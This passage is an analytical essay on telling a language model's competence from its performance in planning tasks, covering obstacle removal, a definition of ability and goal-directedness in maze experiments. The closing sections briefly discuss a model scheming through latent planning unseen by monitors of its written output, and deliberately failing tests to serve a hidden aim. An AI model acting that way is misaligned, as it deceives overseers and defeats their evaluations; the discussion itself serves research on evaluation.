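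Researchers can avoid this by stating the excuse before they see the answers and then testing it. For example, if a model fails block problems because it misreads the starting arrangement, many of its wrong plans should be valid for a slightly different arrangement. The Tower of Hanoi dispute was partly about a similar prediction of where the first wrong move would occur.

Next, they remove the suspected obstacle. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) provides a way to measure the effect by setting the prerequisites of a task *X* to a chosen state *a*:

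Cap(*X*; *a*) = P(*X* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*)).

Here *X* = 1 means that the model succeeds, *A* stands for the prerequisites, and "do" means that the researcher sets them rather than leaving them to the model. The researcher supplies no prerequisite, a correct one or a false one. In the block problem, the prerequisite is a description of the starting arrangement. If a correct description raises the score from 30% to 80%, misreading was probably an important obstacle. If the score stays at 30%, misreading does not explain the failures. A false description helps check whether the model uses what it receives, because a model that relies on the description should do worse with a false one than with none.

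The removal must not supply part of the answer. Restating the starting arrangement is acceptable because it doesn't indicate which block to move first, but listing the arrangement after each step would reveal the whole plan.

Finally, researchers should make the same change for a system that lacks the mechanism. If that system improves as much as the model does, the change does more than remove an obstacle. Removing an obstacle should lower *m*, the chance that a system with the mechanism fails, without changing *s*, the chance that a system without it succeeds. Suppose the model is initially as likely to have the mechanism as to lack it, and *m* falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If *s* stays at 0.05, a success after the change means there is a 95% chance that the model has the mechanism. If the change also raises *s* to 0.5, that chance is only 64%.

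A suitable control can be hard to find, because a weaker system may also lack other abilities, such as reading the problem. The best control is often the same network with the suspected pathway disabled, which is much easier to arrange in a machine than in a person. Millière and Rathkopf regard looking inside the model as the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure.

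Jiang and Zhai's questions about people standing in a line show how an excuse for errors can be valid in one range and not in another. On the questions in their original wording, with lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% correctly without written reasoning and 99.9% at its highest reasoning effort. The extra reasoning gave the model no hint about the order of the people, so too little computation probably caused most of the errors.

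With 2,048 people, the model at its highest effort still answered 94.0% of questions correctly in the original wording, but only 65.0% in an equivalent one. None of its answers were cut off, so blaming a lack of room would require new evidence. Jiang and Zhai point out that this last test also changed the mix of wordings, so length alone may not be responsible. The successes also need caution, because the questions are about the two ends of the line and each end appears in only one statement. A model can find the answer from one of these statements without reconstructing the order.

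Each time researchers remove an obstacle and the model still fails, the remaining failures become harder to excuse. The same happened with Nim the chimpanzee once sign language had removed the need to speak. Someone who claims that the model has the competence to plan can still name a new obstacle each time, but the claim becomes untestable only if they refuse to say which change would make the model succeed.

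### Ability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition of ability that allows for obstacles without excusing every failure. They begin with the view they think most machine learning researchers hold, that a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least some conditions. They object that the model might succeed by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct sum without adding the numbers.

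They therefore add trying to the definition, so that a model has an ability if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They deliberately give "trying" a minimal meaning. The model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, whether or not the answer is right. A researcher can test this by changing the problem slightly. The answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that always outputs 57 fails because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24.

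To apply the definition, researchers choose a set of problems and several sets of conditions, such as different prompts. They decide in advance what counts as trying, discard every output that doesn't qualify, and count successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin treat the tokenizer, the prompt and the method of picking each token as background conditions rather than parts of the model. On this view, a model still has an ability when a bad tokenizer hides it.

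They also distinguish two ways a prompt can help. Worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while a chain of thought makes its attempts more likely to succeed. This distinction is useful for planning tests because a low score may come from attempting the wrong task or from failing at the right one.

In a block problem, a new goal that requires a different first move is a relevant change, and listing the blocks in another order is an irrelevant one. Suppose 40 of 100 answers respond properly to both kinds of change, and 36 of those 40 are valid plans. If only those 40 count as attempts, the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts but solves only 36% of the problems. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it may well have the ability to plan, but its benchmark score would still justify calling it unreliable.

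Discarding the other 60 answers before counting is a problem because many of them might be copied from a familiar plan with the names changed, as GPT-4's airplane plan seems to have been. Critics such as Kambhampati would regard those answers as the main evidence against the model. Harding and Sharadin partly address this by warning against confident claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems. Anyone who uses their procedure to judge planning should therefore report the share of discarded answers next to the success rate.

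They also discuss a known counterexample to accounts of this kind. A person might be able to dance, but not by trying to, because trying makes her nervous and she flails. They also imagine training that works so well that a model never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. One repair is to say that a system has an ability only if some action is practically available to it and would lead to the result if tried. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it.

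If a model always copies familiar plans, the claim that it could plan well but doesn't is hard to test and of little use in predicting what it will do. It helps to check whether any realistic prompt gets the model to work from the stated rules instead.

The test for trying is based only on outputs, so it can't distinguish two methods that give the same answers. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model has the ability if it uses a shortcut that works in every case. Distinguishing such a shortcut from lookahead requires evidence about the model's internal states, which their framework allows as part of the definition of success.

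### Whether the distinction fits language models at all

Some linguists deny that current language models have competence and performance in the human sense. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), Ziv, Lan and colleagues expand on co-author Roni Katzir's earlier objection. People find nested sentences harder as the nesting deepens, which shows in their reaction times and errors, whereas they simply judge "John ate apple the" to be bad. Ziv and colleagues attribute the difficulty to limits on human memory. They see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles nested sentences, so they see nothing in the model that corresponds to the distinction between competence and performance.

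They add that people can tell a correct sentence from a likely one. Speakers often make mistakes like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table," but they still recognize them as mistakes. A language model provides probabilities, and it is unclear whether it separately represents correctness.

The argument about correctness doesn't apply to planning. The rules of the problem determine whether a sequence of moves reaches the goal, and a program can check this without using the model's probabilities. A researcher can therefore define success without assuming that the model represents correctness.

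The argument about time and memory does apply, but experiments can test what it predicts. Extra time helped the Sokoban network, and it helped GPT-5.4 answer questions about the line of people. These results don't refute Ziv and colleagues, who were writing about sentence structure and about models as theories of human language. A critic could also say that a model that writes out its reasoning is using a different method, not the same one with more time. That objection is less convincing for the Sokoban network, which wrote nothing and reused the same layers.

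Hu and Levy's comparison of probabilities with prompted answers suggests another basis for the distinction between competence and performance. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a similar case outside grammar. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format, but may still give the right completion a higher probability.

For planning, the distinction between competence and performance is best supported where researchers can identify which parts of a network find a solution and which parts interfere with it. The distinction then describes a difference in the network, whether or not that difference resembles the one in people. Where nobody has identified such parts, attributing a failure to performance is a hypothesis. Ziv and colleagues themselves leave open the possibility that interpretability research will find a notion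 of correctness inside language models.

### What lookahead says about goals

Planning usually serves a goal, but planning a word doesn't show that the model has an objective. Claude's "rabbit" was a target for one line, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it mattered after that. When researchers suppressed it, the model wrote toward "habit" instead. If anything remained constant, it was the requirement to rhyme, which came from the poem in the prompt.

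The features support this reading. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning features seem to represent the planned word in general, not only when the model is planning. An "accountant" feature that helps to choose "an" is therefore not a special representation of something the model is trying to achieve. Hanna and Ameisen see a safety concern in latent planning because it could let a model scheme, or pursue hidden aims, without alerting anyone who monitors its written output. But this concern is about what a model with hidden aims could do, and lookahead to a rhyme is not evidence that a model has such aims.

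A system with a lasting objective would steer different tasks toward the same outcome, return to it after an obstacle, and keep pursuing it when the prompt was reworded. Inside the system, researchers would look for a representation that persists through these changes and affects the choice of action in each. The rhyme experiments could not have detected a lasting objective because they covered one kind of task and a span of about a line.

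The opposite inference also fails, since a poor chess player may badly want to win. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an AI system's consistent failure may likewise reflect limited capability, not the absence of a goal. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes toward a marked square. They gave every cell exactly one token to limit problems with tokenization.

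The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew and the walls became denser. But its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. One would expect these results from a system that aims at the goal square but has limited ability to find a route. A benchmark of large mazes alone might have suggested that the model was not pursuing the square at all.

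Other results are harder to interpret. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The key may have acted as a second goal, or it may have been a distraction, since keys in games and puzzles are usually there for a reason. The number of detours alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

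Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's planned moves from its activations. Before the model reasoned in writing, its activations contained more information about later moves, and afterward they mostly reflected the next one. But decoding alone can't show that the model uses the plan. Millière and Buckner compare it to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might be able to do this, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

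The prompt specified the destination in all of these mazes, so the results are evidence that the model can pursue an assigned goal, but they provide little evidence about whether it has an objective that would persist under a new prompt. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness relative to what a model is able to do and found that it differs from performance. Such a measure avoids treating a weak planner as a system without goals.

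A system with a hidden aim could fail a test on purpose if failing served that aim, so a low score on a planning benchmark is poor evidence that a model has no lasting objective. To find out whether it has one, researchers would have to vary the task, the instructions and the obstacles, and check whether its behavior keeps leading to the same outcome.
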